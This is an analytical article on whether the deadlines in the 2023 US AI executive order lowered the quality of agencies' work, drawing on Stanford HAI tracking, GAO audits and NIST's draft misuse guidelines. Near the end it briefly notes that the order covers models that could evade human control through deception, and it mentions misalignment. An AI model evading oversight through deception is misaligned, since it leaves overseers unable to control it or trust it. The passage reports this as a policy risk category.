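# How deadlines in AI executive orders affected the quality of technical policy work

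## What did the 2023 order require, and what made its deadlines hard?

Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", was the Biden administration's main directive on AI. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Before it was revoked, US federal agencies worked through about 150 tasks under it, including guidelines for AI developers, risk assessments for critical infrastructure, reports on jobs and new hiring rules. Most of the tasks had deadlines, and most of those fell within a year. An ordinary federal regulation takes between one and two years on average, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*. Scholars have long asked whether deadlines lower the quality of other government agencies' work or only speed it up, and the 2023 order raises the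 same question.

### Why an executive order

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, mainly to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) traces their legal force to the president's own constitutional powers and to powers that Congress has delegated by statute. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to agencies, normally circulates a draft to the agencies concerned, often for three rounds of comment. The Justice Department then checks that the draft is lawful. Agencies can therefore usually object to a deadline before the president signs, although presidents have skipped this procedure without legal consequence.

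The opening section of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gives the "rapid speed at which AI capabilities are advancing" as a reason to act. Congress was moving more slowly. *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump, notes that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had just held the second in a series of AI forums that he hoped would lead to a legislative framework, with the next two due on 1 November. Britain was also about to host a global AI summit. An executive order needed no vote and could draw on existing laws. To make companies report on their most powerful models, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute on industry and national defence. But an order is less durable than legislation, since a later president can generally revoke it.

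The order's definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Biden encouraged but did not require to act.

### 150 requirements and their dates

Researchers at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) went through the order line by line within three weeks. In *By the Numbers* (2023), they counted 150 requirements and more than 50 federal bodies responsible for leading at least one. Bodies within the Executive Office of the President had 25 and the Commerce Department had 24. Another 13 were assigned to all agencies or to a loosely described group, such as every agency that funds life-science research.

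The requirements differed greatly in size, which a raw count doesn't show. A meeting of the heads of civil rights offices counts as one requirement, and so does a set of guidelines for testing dual-use foundation models. The order uses that term for powerful general AI models that could seriously threaten security or public safety, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

To sort the requirements, Stanford HAI used a scheme that Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) had developed in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* for earlier AI laws and orders:

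- A *time-boxed* requirement has a specified date for completion.
- An *open-ended* requirement has something to complete but no date.
- An *ongoing* requirement has neither a date nor a concrete product. Many begin with verbs such as "prioritize" or "streamline".

By this scheme, 108 of the 150 requirements (72 percent) had deadlines and 42 had no date. The share with deadlines was 90 percent in the section on AI safety and security, the most technical part of the order, and half in the sections on workers and on privacy.

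The order staggered its deadlines, counting from the day it was signed. The four most important are listed below, each with a typical task. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department body that wrote most of the technical guidelines the order required.

| Days allowed | Date due | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 28 January 2024 | Agencies that oversee critical infrastructure assess how the use of AI could expose it to failures or attacks, and send the assessments to the Department of Homeland Security |
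| 180 | 27 April 2024 | The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sets up a framework to encourage sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders |
| 270 | 26 July 2024 | NIST writes a companion for generative AI to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide |
| 365 | 29 October 2024 | NIST writes guidelines for judging differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what data can reveal about any one person |

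Smaller groups of tasks were due after 30, 45, 60, 120, 150 and 240 days, and ten of these tasks were due before the end of 2023. Nearly a fifth of all tasks with deadlines were due within 90 days, and 94 percent were due within a year.

Some deadlines depended on when earlier work was finished. Commerce had 240 days to report on ways to label and detect AI-generated content, then 180 days from that report to write guidance on the same subject. After that, OMB had 180 days to tell agencies how to label their own content. If each step had taken the full time allowed, the last would have been due 600 days after the order was signed, in June 2025.

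Other tasks were due before the work they depended on. Commerce had 90 days to make companies start reporting the results of safety tests that followed NIST's guidance, but NIST had 270 days to write the guidance. The order set provisional rules so that reporting could start on time. Until the guidance existed, companies would report the results of any tests they had run for certain listed dangers, including biological weapons. Until Commerce defined its own threshold for which models triggered reporting, the threshold would be 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological data.

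Stanford HAI offered two possible reasons for the order's short deadlines. Many tasks may already have been under way, and the White House may have wanted results before the end of Biden's term, in case a successor revoked the order. Parts of the order support the first reason. It told the Department of Homeland Security to "continue" a rulemaking on H-1B work visas, and the pilot of a shared computing resource for AI researchers, due within 90 days, followed recommendations from an existing task force. The timing fits the second reason, since the 365-day tasks were due a week before the presidential election. Both may be true, but the first matters for judging quality, because the number of days in the order is not always the time an agency spent on the work.

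### Where the pressure came from

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a study of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, defines a deadline as a target time combined with a penalty that the agency bears for missing it. The penalty may outweigh everything else in the agency's decision or be one consideration among several, and some deadlines are merely nominal. A deadline is hard, in this sense, if it sets a fixed date for a task and the agency bears some penalty for missing it.

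Congress can attach the heaviest consequences to a missed deadline. If a statute gives no date, the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, still requires action within a "reasonable time", but courts give agencies a good deal of room. A date in the statute makes it easier for people harmed by the delay to sue. Federal courts disagree about what to do when an agency misses that date. Some routinely order the agency to act, while others weigh the missed date along with the agency's competing priorities. Sylvester (2024) argues for the stricter approach. Congress can also write what lawyers call a hammer, a consequence that takes effect automatically if the agency misses the date. Under a 1984 hazardous waste law, certain disposal methods would become illegal if the regulations for them were late. Under a 1990 food labeling law, the agency's proposed rules would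 take effect if the final rules were not ready within 24 months.

Courts set their own deadlines when they find an agency's delay unreasonable. In 1983 a federal appeals court gave the government thirty days to propose a workplace safety rule that was three years late. But a judge who orders an agency to act cannot dictate what it decides, so even strong enforcement like this only makes the agency act promptly.

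Courts generally cannot review presidential deadlines, according to *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (Mastrodimos, 2023), because the president is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act and courts do not enforce executive orders. Most courts do enforce deadlines that agencies write into their own regulations, so an agency can be more tightly bound in law by its own deadline than by the president's.

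The 2023 order's closing section, Section 13, contains the usual terms. It says the order is not intended to "create any right or benefit, substantive or procedural" that someone could enforce in court against the government. It also makes every task subject to the availability of appropriations, which gave agencies without the money an excuse. Deadlines had slipped under such terms before. Lawrence and colleagues found that OMB issued a memorandum on the regulation of AI, due under a 2019 executive order, about 16 months late.

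Most research on agency deadlines concerns penalties, and Wu (2025) argues that it has neglected rewards for delivering on time. The 2023 order attached neither penalties nor rewards to its deadlines, so the consequences for lateness had to come from the White House and publicity.

Section 12 set up a White House AI Council, led by the president's deputy chief of staff for policy, and made "timely implementation" part of its job. The 28 officials it named as members included the heads of most of the departments with tasks to finish, so many of the officials responsible for the work also sat on the body that oversaw its progress.

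White House fact sheets followed the same calendar. Stanford HAI's public tracker of the order dates them 29 January, 28 March, 29 April, 26 July and 30 October 2024, each within two days of the 90-, 150-, 180-, 270- or 365-day mark. A department with nothing to report on one of those days would have been missing from a list that the president's staff had drawn up. Stanford's tracker added some outside pressure. Its researchers had come to believe, from following the earlier orders, that agencies fulfilled more requirements once someone was publicly counting them.

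Missing a deadline had real consequences for an agency. Carpenter and colleagues point out that anyone can see a missed deadline, whereas the damage from a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear. They were writing about agencies whose budgets depend on punctuality, which was not the case here, but the same imbalance applies. A fact sheet records that a guideline exists, not how good it is, so an agency under that kind of scrutiny has a reason to put meeting the deadline ahead of improving the content.

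The wording of many tasks made the deadlines easier to meet. The State Department had 120 days to "consider initiating" a rulemaking on exchange visitors, which it could do without changing anything. Commerce had 90 days to propose rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but no date for making them final. NIST had to "establish" guidelines on testing but only launch an initiative on benchmarks. This phrasing may be sensible, since nobody can finish a regulation in three months. It also leaves room for narrowing, which is meeting a deadline with something smaller, less final or less public than the order's text suggests. The deadlines had little legal force but a fair amount of political force, which had more effect on whether agencies delivered than on what they delivered.

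### What "quality" can mean for a guideline or a report

Carpenter and colleagues distinguish between the procedural quality and the outcome quality of official work, which people conflate when they call it good or bad. Procedural quality is how carefully an agency did the work, including its evidence, method, consultation and review. Outcome quality is whether the result proved correct, useful or harmful. A hurried document can still turn out right, particularly if its writers had been thinking about the subject for years, and careful work can turn out wrong.

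Researchers can measure outcome quality for a drug by matching withdrawals, new label warnings and safety alerts to its approval date. Carpenter and colleagues describe such a measure as rare in political science, and most of the 2023 order's deliverables lack one. NIST's guidelines are voluntary, so a company may follow one, ignore it, or already be doing what it recommends. If no AI system helps anyone build a weapon, nobody can tell how much a document on testing contributed. The infrastructure risk assessments went to Homeland Security, and the order did not require anyone to publish them. The order was revoked less than three months after its 365-day deadlines, which left little time for results to show.

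There is no direct measure of quality, so the evidence has to come from three available comparisons. The simplest is between each deliverable and the order's text. The order specified some tasks in detail. For example, OMB's guidance on the government's own use of AI had to cover nine listed matters, and Commerce's report on AI-generated content had to cover six. A reader can check these item by item. This check catches omissions and delays but reveals little about whether the content is right, and a task that asks an agency to "consider" something will pass almost regardless of what the agency does.

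NIST published drafts of two of its companion guides for comment on 29 April 2024, 88 days before the final versions were due. Comparing each draft with its final version shows what outside review and another three months added, which gives some idea of how much worse the guides would have been with a shorter deadline. The comparison is less informative where a change might reflect lobbying or a shift in policy instead of the correction of a mistake.

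The outcomes of deadline-driven work are easier to observe at other agencies. The FDA study found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, which is the best reason to suspect a similar effect in AI policy. But an FDA reviewer decides on one application at a time, and Congress introduced the FDA's deadlines together with industry fees to pay for more staff. The 2023 order set deadlines but could not appropriate money to help agencies meet them.

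## How many of the deadlines were met, and who checked?

According to the White House, agencies met every deadline in the 2023 order. It reported in each of its five fact sheets on the order that agencies had finished everything due by then. The last, *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive* (2024), put the total at more than one hundred tasks, all completed "on schedule".

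Two outside bodies checked these claims in detail. Stanford HAI compared the order's 150 requirements with public evidence, but stopped in June 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could question officials and read internal documents, but examined only 13 tasks. Their findings suggest agencies delivered most of the work on or near the due date and a few tasks late. For a minority of tasks, outsiders cannot tell whether agencies met the deadline.

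### Stanford's count at 90 and 180 days

In February 2024 the Stanford researchers matched the 29 completed actions on the White House's first list to 31 of the order's requirements. Of these, 21 had been due within 90 days, and the other ten had later dates or none. In Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), they gave each requirement one of three labels:

- *Implemented* means that public evidence other than the fact sheets, such as an agency announcement or a news report, shows the agency did all of it.
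- *In progress* means that the agency did only part of it, that the extent of the work is unclear, or that the task needs continuing effort.
- *Not verifiably implemented* means that the researchers found no conclusive public evidence apart from the fact sheets.

The same team repeated the exercise after the 180-day mark and published the results in Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order*. This second count covered 69 tasks, including the original 21.

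| | Due within 90 days | Due within 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| White House: complete | 21 | 69 |
| Stanford: implemented | 11 (52%) | 49 (71%) |
| Stanford: in progress | 8 (38%) | 11 (16%) |
| Stanford: not verifiably implemented | 2 (10%) | 9 (13%) |

The 90-day results support three different success rates. Counting only the tasks that Stanford confirmed as finished gives 52 percent (11 of 21). Adding the eight in progress gives 90 percent (19 of 21), and taking the White House's word for the rest gives 100 percent. Stanford's February 2024 analysis reported a 90 percent success rate, while a later summary page, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, reported that the team could confirm only 52 percent. At 180 days, the same three methods give 71, 87 and 100 percent.

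The two lower figures differ because of the "in progress" label, which covers quite different situations. Commerce had 90 days to make companies start reporting on their most powerful models. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, announced at a public event on 26 January 2024 that the department was doing so. Stanford still marked the task as in progress, partly because Commerce had not named the companies and partly because it would have to keep collecting and evaluating their reports. The second reason would have prevented the task from ever counting as finished. Stanford had a better reason for giving a visa task the same label. The State Department had renewed and expanded its interview waivers, but Stanford found no evidence that it had done anything else to speed up visas or secure enough appointments. The 52 percent figure therefore leaves out some completed work, while the 90 percent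 figure includes some half-done work.

"Implemented" is also a looser label than it sounds. Most of the evidence came from the agency responsible for the task, so Stanford's check was independent of the White House's fact sheets but not of the government. Some of the ratings were generous. For example, Stanford HAI marked the Energy Department's work on tools for building scientific AI models as implemented, although the note beside that entry describes the work as in progress. The label means only that an agency produced something, and the researchers did not assess the quality of the work.

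### What "unverified" leaves open

An agency may have finished a task without leaving any public evidence, and Stanford accepted that security sometimes justified this. The Department of Homeland Security did not publish the infrastructure risk assessments, for example, and even naming the agencies that had not finished theirs could have shown which were unprepared. Similarly, the only outside evidence Stanford had found by the end of May 2024 of the Defense Department's trial of AI for finding software flaws was a news report in which an Army spokesperson named the tool. Stanford gave the benefit of the doubt in both cases and marked the work as in progress.

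Information was also missing about work that was not sensitive. The White House reported that the Transportation Department had set up a new working group on AI and asked several advisory bodies for advice, but Stanford could find nothing more about either step. The Department of Health and Human Services first disclosed its AI task force in an official's oral testimony to Congress, and Stanford eventually confirmed that the group was active partly through its own contacts with the department. AI.gov had once collected information on agencies' AI work under earlier orders, but by then it mainly advertised government jobs.

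The wording of the order explains many of the remaining cases, because agencies could complete the tasks without leaving public evidence. Stanford's tracker shows at least seven unverified tasks that were due by the 180-day mark. Five concern visas, and three of those only asked the State Department to "consider" a change, which may leave no public document if officials decide against it. The sixth was a Labor Department report to the president on helping workers displaced by AI, which the order did not require anyone to publish. The seventh was advice on recruiting technical staff for law enforcement, and the White House reported that officials had shared it with "appropriate agencies".

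A task's absence from the fact sheets doesn't prove that the agency missed its deadline, either. Commerce proposed rules on foreign resellers of American cloud services about three months early, but as of late May 2024 Stanford had found no mention of the proposal in any White House statement.

### The claims for 270 and 365 days

Stanford last updated the status of each task on 18 June 2024, more than five weeks before the 270-day deadline. Of the 108 tasks with deadlines, 39, including NIST's main technical guidelines, were due after the 180-day mark. Evidence on whether these tasks were finished on time comes mainly from government statements and whatever documents the agencies released.

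The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported on 26 July that agencies had completed every 270-day task on schedule. Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) relayed the announcement the same day. It added that a Trump administration would find the order much harder to repeal if agencies had already finished most of the tasks. This gave the White House a reason to present the work as done.

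One reporter looked for the documents. FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments* identified three tasks that the White House had marked complete but whose results were not public:

- a national security memorandum on AI, which a spokesperson said had gone to the president
- a Commerce Department report on powerful AI models whose weights, the numerical parameters that determine how they behave, are freely available
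- guidance from the Chief Data Officers Council on the security risks of releasing federal data

Officials probably submitted the first two documents on time. The order required them to send the president a proposed memorandum and a report, but not to publish either by the deadline. Commerce said it had delivered its report and expected to publish it the following week, and by late October the White House listed both documents as released. The council did not immediately answer FedScoop's request for a copy of the third document.

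The July fact sheet also made the list of accomplishments look longer than the order's tasks justified. It included a call to action on image-based sexual abuse that the White House said grew out of a speech by Vice President Kamala Harris. It also included the AI Safety Institute's guidelines on the misuse of powerful models, which were still a draft for public comment.

One task appears to have slipped between fact sheets. In April 2024 the White House announced that agencies would make research grants conditional on buying synthetic DNA and RNA from sellers that screen their orders. The requirement would start 180 days after the screening framework was released, in late October. In the October fact sheet, the start had moved to 2025. The agencies may have adopted the condition on time with a later starting date, so this does not prove that they missed the deadline. But in the same fact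 sheet, the White House reported that every task was complete and on schedule, without mentioning that the start had moved.

### What GAO checked

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-24-107332, September 2024) covers 13 of the order's requirements, all about managing AI inside government or hiring people with AI skills. GAO chose requirements that were due by the end of March 2024, affected the whole government and had clear deliverables. Its auditors compared agencies' documents with the text of the order, interviewed officials, and rated all 13 requirements as fully implemented as of June 2024.

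GAO had access to evidence that Stanford did not, and it also checked some of the content. It found that OMB's guidance on the government's own use of AI included all nine required matters. OMB issued the guidance on 28 March 2024, the day it was due.

We can't infer much about the rest of the order from this result, however, because GAO chose requirements with clear deliverables, which left out many of the vaguest ones. Several of the 13 were administrative steps such as convening a council, and some were easy to satisfy. The Technology Modernization Board, which recommends technology projects for federal funding, had 30 days to "consider" giving priority to AI. Officials told GAO that the board had considered the idea verbally at two meetings in November 2023, and GAO accepted this as full implementation. GAO also counted OMB's requirement on instructions for agencies' annual lists of AI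 uses as met, based on a draft update and a set of instructions from early 2023, months before Biden signed the order.

GAO did not rate agencies on whether they met deadlines. Its dates contradict FedScoop's report that agencies had fully implemented all 13 requirements by the March 2024 deadline. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for other agencies, did not issue what one of the 13 required until 27 June 2024, five months late.

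### Which tasks were late

Stanford's tracker and GAO's audit together show three tasks that were plainly late by the order's own dates.

| Task | Due | Delivered | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA issues a framework for giving AI tools priority in FedRAMP, the government's security approval process for cloud services | 28 January 2024 | 27 June 2024 | 151 days |
| The Labor Department asks for public comment on which occupations lack enough qualified US workers | 14 December 2023 | 15 December online, 21 December in the Federal Register | 1 to 7 days |
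| The Department of Housing and Urban Development issues guidance on AI in tenant screening and housing advertisements | 27 April 2024 | Announced 2 May 2024 | 5 days |

Many other 180-day documents came out on Monday 29 April because the deadline fell on a Saturday, and calling them late would be pedantic.

The FedRAMP framework is the only item in the table with a long delay, and the White House did not acknowledge it. The order told GSA to "develop and issue" a framework within 90 days. FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024) is dated 26 January, two days before the deadline, but is marked "draft pre-decisional". On 29 January, the White House reported in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that agencies had completed all the 90-day actions. It repeated the claim in April, adding that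 they had done so on time. These claims are true only if a draft counts as issuing the framework.

The delay held up cloud companies, which could not apply for priority review until the final version came out, but it also allowed for consultation. GSA reported in *Making access to AI a priority* (2024) that it had received more than 200 comments on the draft in under two months, and credited them with strengthening the framework.

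The Labor Department's principles for employers were probably late as well. The order gave the department 180 days to "develop and publish" principles and best practices on AI in the workplace, covering job displacement, labor standards and the use of workers' data. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions 180 Days Following President Biden's Landmark* (2024) reported that agencies had "developed" them but did not mention publication. The White House did not report that Labor had "released" them until its October fact sheet. Stanford marked the task as implemented based on a page of questions and answers for federal contractors, which its tracker dates 9 May, and noted that the page did not mention job displacement. That label was probably too generous, because the page concerns contractors' existing legal obligations and the White House had listed similar guidance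 for contractors as a separate achievement.

The Council of Economic Advisers had the same 180 days to send the president a report on how AI affects the labor market. Stanford counted a chapter in the Economic Report of the President, published on 21 March, as this report, which would make the Council more than a month early. The White House recorded only that the Council had "submitted a report", without saying which one. If it meant the chapter, the Council met the deadline with part of a volume it produces every year, and the order may have prompted little new work. The White House may have meant a separate document, but Stanford's tracker contains no evidence of one.

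In other cases the completion date is missing. Commerce's report on AI-generated content was due on 26 June 2024. The White House announced a month later that NIST had submitted it, but did not say on what day.

Agencies finished some tasks early. The Energy Department announced its new office for AI and other emerging technologies more than four months ahead of the deadline, and Labor issued its guidance on AI in contractors' hiring six months ahead. MeriTalk, a trade publication, counted 17 tasks that agencies reported finishing at the 270-day mark, two of them more than three months early. These margins suggest that some of the work was already under way when Biden signed the order.

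### Why agencies did better than under earlier mandates

Agencies had a much worse record with earlier AI mandates. In December 2022, Stanford published a white paper on two executive orders from Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The researchers checked the status of each requirement and searched more than 200 agencies for key documents, including lists of the AI systems they used. Stanford HAI described the result as "weak and inconsistent implementation".

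A year later, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) similarly reported that agencies had not met all the existing requirements and that there was still no government-wide guidance on how to acquire and use AI. OMB was responsible for that guidance, and other agencies could not write the plans that depended on it.

Deadlines cannot fully explain the improvement, because the earlier mandates had them too. OMB's memorandum on regulating AI came more than a year late under the 2019 order. GAO's 2023 audit, as quoted in Fox News' *Lawmakers, tech experts sound alarm over artificial intelligence's potential dangers*, found that key efforts to manage AI better "have missed deadlines and are not yet completed".

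Deadlines seem to have affected which tasks agencies finished first under the 2023 order. In its 180-day results, Stanford counted 54 of the 150 requirements as implemented, including 49 of the 69 already due and only five of the other 81. Part of this difference comes from the method, since 42 of the 81 had no deadline, and many of those called for continuing work that is rarely counted as implemented. The White House may also have set early deadlines for the tasks it knew agencies could finish quickly.

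The Stanford researchers gave more of the credit to clearer drafting and closer scrutiny. Compared with earlier orders, the 2023 order defined tasks more precisely, named who was responsible and set out reporting duties. After the 2022 findings, Congress had also held hearings and asked agencies for regular updates. Officials told GAO that the White House AI Council met every four to six weeks. The researchers have some stake in this explanation, because their tracking was part of the scrutiny.

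In December 2023, GAO found that OMB had not yet issued its guidance on AI. OMB issued it on the last of the 150 days allowed by the 2023 order, and a companion memorandum on buying AI followed in October 2024. The deadline, the detailed instructions and the White House's attention all came together, so it is hard to separate their effects.

Some of the improvement may reflect better evidence rather than better work. The 2022 researchers had trouble verifying what agencies had done, so part of the weakness they found may have been that agencies published too little about their work. In 2024, researchers could use the fact sheets to see what to look for.

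Agencies were less diligent about their older obligations. GAO's 2023 audit made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on meeting existing AI requirements. By August 2024, just after the White House had announced that every 270-day task was complete, 16 of the 19 had not carried out any of theirs. The White House did not publish fact sheets about those recommendations, which suggests that its attention did more to get the new deadlines met than any general gain in capacity. Another possibility is that agencies met the new deadlines by leaving older work undone.

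## Which tasks were narrowed or left as drafts?

Six of the technical tasks in the 2023 order may have been narrowed. The White House reported each one complete, but a reader of the order might have expected more than the responsible agency had shown by then.

The order's wording required only a proposal for some tasks. The White House counted one draft guideline as finished, and two agencies did narrower work than the order described. For two other tasks, there was little evidence of completion beyond a White House statement.

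| Task | The order's wording | Due | What appeared | How the gap arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security memorandum on AI | Submit "a proposed" memorandum to the president | 26 July 2024 | Proposal sent by 26 July; memorandum issued 24 October 2024 | Undemanding wording |
| Rule on foreign cloud customers | "Propose regulations" | 28 January and 27 April 2024 | Proposed rule, 29 January 2024 | Undemanding wording |
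| Reports from developers of the largest models | "Require" information "on an ongoing basis" | 28 January 2024 | One survey, 26 January; proposed rule, 11 September 2024 | Reduced scope |
| Testing guidelines for dual-use foundation models | "Establish appropriate guidelines" | 26 July 2024 | Drafts on 26 July 2024 and 15 January 2025 | Draft counted as completion; reduced scope |
| AI-generated content | "Submit a report", with two sets of guidance to follow | 26 June 2024 for the report | Submission announced 26 July 2024 | Report not released with the announcement |
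| Energy Department's evaluation tools and testbeds | "Develop" and "implement a plan" | 26 July 2024 | Completion announced 26 July 2024 | Few public details in the announcement; undemanding wording |

### Tasks that ended with a proposal

The national security memorandum is the mildest case. The order gave two of the president's senior aides 270 days to run an interagency process and submit a proposed text to him. FedScoop described the memorandum as essentially a national security version of OMB's March 2024 guidance on the government's own use of AI. According to NIST's draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), President Biden issued the memorandum on 24 October 2024. That was 90 days after the proposal was due and 360 days after he signed the order.

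The order set no date for the president's own decision, so nobody was late, but the public still had nothing to read in July. Before the text was available, fifteen civil society groups and individuals had urged the administration to set "meaningful standards" for AI in national security. Three months is a short wait, though, because a president needs time to consider a proposal and the White House planned to release only the unclassified parts.

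The rule on cloud customers also never got past the proposal stage. The order gave Commerce 90 days to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It gave Commerce 180 days to propose that foreign resellers of American cloud services also be required to verify who their customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that also runs export controls, published both proposals in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) on Monday 29 January 2024, the first working day after the 90-day deadline.

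Stanford marked both requirements as implemented because the order called for only a proposal. But Commerce also had to determine, within the same 90 days, the technical conditions that would make a model dangerous enough to report. According to the summary in Stanford HAI's tracker, the proposed rule left that decision for the Secretary to make later. The order already included a provisional threshold, so the omission did little harm while the rule was only a proposal.

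Much of the work on this rule was older than the order. An executive order of 19 January 2021 had already directed Commerce to propose rules for cloud providers, and Bureau of Industry and Security staff drew on comments on a September 2021 notice. More than two years had passed since that notice without a proposal, and the 90-day deadline seems to have prompted Commerce to publish one. The order set no deadline for a final rule, and FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry on a website that pairs proposed rules with final ones, lists no final version. That is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the order's wording.

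The deadline does little to explain what happened after January 2024. Comments closed on 29 April, almost nine months before President Trump revoked the order, and some of them were unfavorable. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but found "multiple deficiencies" that would make the rule ineffective. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, supported checks on customers' identity. They wanted Commerce to hold back the provisions on monitoring AI models until allies had adopted similar rules, presumably because customers could otherwise rent the same computing power elsewhere. A few more months of drafting would not have resolved that objection, because the solution depended on other governments.

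The revocation isn't a full explanation either, because the identity checks had a basis in the 2021 order, which Trump signed on the last full day of his first term. Opposition to the rule, or a lack of interest in it, probably mattered more.

The executive order gave the Defense Department 120 days, until 27 February 2024, to sign a contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for a study of AI and biological risks, but it set no deadline for the study itself. The White House reported in March that the department had signed. At the end of April the Academies were still choosing the study committee, which was to meet for the first time on 14 June.

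### One survey in place of regular reports

The requirement on developers of the largest models had much firmer wording. Within 90 days, Commerce "shall require" companies building or planning dual-use foundation models to report to the government "on an ongoing basis" about their training plans, the security of their model weights, and the results of red-team tests. In these tests, people try to make a system do something harmful. Anyone who owned or was building a very large computing cluster had to report it too.

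BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. Secretary Raimondo and the White House both described a lasting duty to report. Raimondo said that companies would have to share results "every time they train a new large language model", and the White House announced on 29 January that developers "now must share this information on the most powerful AI systems".

Later documents describe something smaller. On 9 September 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the bureau called the January exercise a "pilot survey". The lasting duty appeared two days later as a proposal, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have worked as follows:

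- Each quarter, a company would notify BIS if it was developing a model or cluster above certain thresholds, or planned to within six months.
- BIS would send the company detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.
- A company that had answered the January survey in full would report only what had changed since then.
- A company that no longer met the thresholds would confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop filing.

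By the due date, Commerce had collected information once, and the "ongoing" part of the task was still a proposal 317 days after Biden signed the order.

The survey may also have reached fewer organizations than the order covered. BIS sent it to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. The order required any company, individual or organization with a large cluster to report it, even if it trained no models of its own. The White House said in January that companies also had to report their clusters, but Stanford's researchers noticed that Raimondo had not mentioned clusters in her announcement.

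Commerce had good reasons to begin with a survey. The Defense Production Act lets the government obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so Commerce could question known developers at once. A standing duty that also binds companies the government has not yet identified is hard to create without a regulation, and a regulation normally requires public comment. In September, Commerce was still asking how often companies should report, how it should store data it called "extremely sensitive", and which thresholds should apply. If it had issued a final rule within 90 days, it would have settled those questions without hearing from anyone who had to comply.

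Legal caution may have slowed the rule as well. Commerce devoted much of the notice to arguing that AI models belong to the industrial base that the act covers, with examples from aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software. Stanford's tracker also mentions resistance from companies, lobbyists and members of Congress. Commerce allowed only 30 days for comments, compared with three months for the cloud rule. The rule was still not final in AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online AI policy archive based on a mid-November copy. Trump revoked the order about four months after the proposal came out. An ordinary regulation takes one to two years, so the rule would probably have been unfinished by then even without objections.

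Of the six cases, this one comes closest to narrowing a task without saying so. Commerce had a good reason to start with a survey, but the White House announced the survey as if it were the finished system.

### NIST's testing guidelines

NIST had 270 days to "establish appropriate guidelines", including procedures and processes, that would let developers red-team their models, especially dual-use foundation models. As part of this work, NIST had to provide guidelines on "assessing and managing the safety, security, and trustworthiness" of those models and help make testing environments available.

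The AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST, published NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also known as AI 800-1, as an initial public draft on 26 July 2024, the day the task was due. NIST released final versions of three other documents under the order that day, according to *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2024). NIST had published drafts of those documents in the spring and had time to revise them. AI 800-1 was first published on the deadline, so NIST could not have taken public comments on it and finalized it by then.

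The institute had started late. On 21 December 2023, NIST asked for public input on its tasks under the order. Raimondo announced the institute's leaders on 7 February 2024, less than six months before the guidelines were due.

The draft sets out seven objectives, from anticipating how people might misuse a model to being open about the risks. Under each objective it lists practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and documents a developer could share as evidence. To anticipate misuse, for example, a developer would keep a list of threat profiles, each naming a type of attacker, the intended harmful task and the model capability that would help. The developer would estimate how much the model adds to tools the attacker already has. Before training a new model, the developer would predict its dangerous capabilities by comparing it with existing models.

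The July draft was narrower than the order, which referred to safety, security and trustworthiness in general. The draft dealt only with deliberate misuse. The institute left out bias, discrimination and hallucination and directed readers to other guidelines for those, which is reasonable. Leaving out accidents is harder to justify. A footnote in the second draft excludes accidental harms to public safety. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the focus on malicious actors but noted the need for future guidance on accidents and on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model includes one that could evade human control through deception. The first draft listed "deception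 and obfuscation" among the risks of misuse, but the second omits it from the corresponding list.

The draft also fell short on testing. Measuring misuse risk, the objective closest to red-teaming, was one of seven, and no separate section covered how to design the tests. The state of the science partly explains this. The institute warned that few methods existed for judging whether safeguards work under real conditions, and that a model's score on one task may reveal little about its performance on another. In its comments on the draft, the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, asked the institute to label practices as "aspirational" where it could not yet offer technical guidance.

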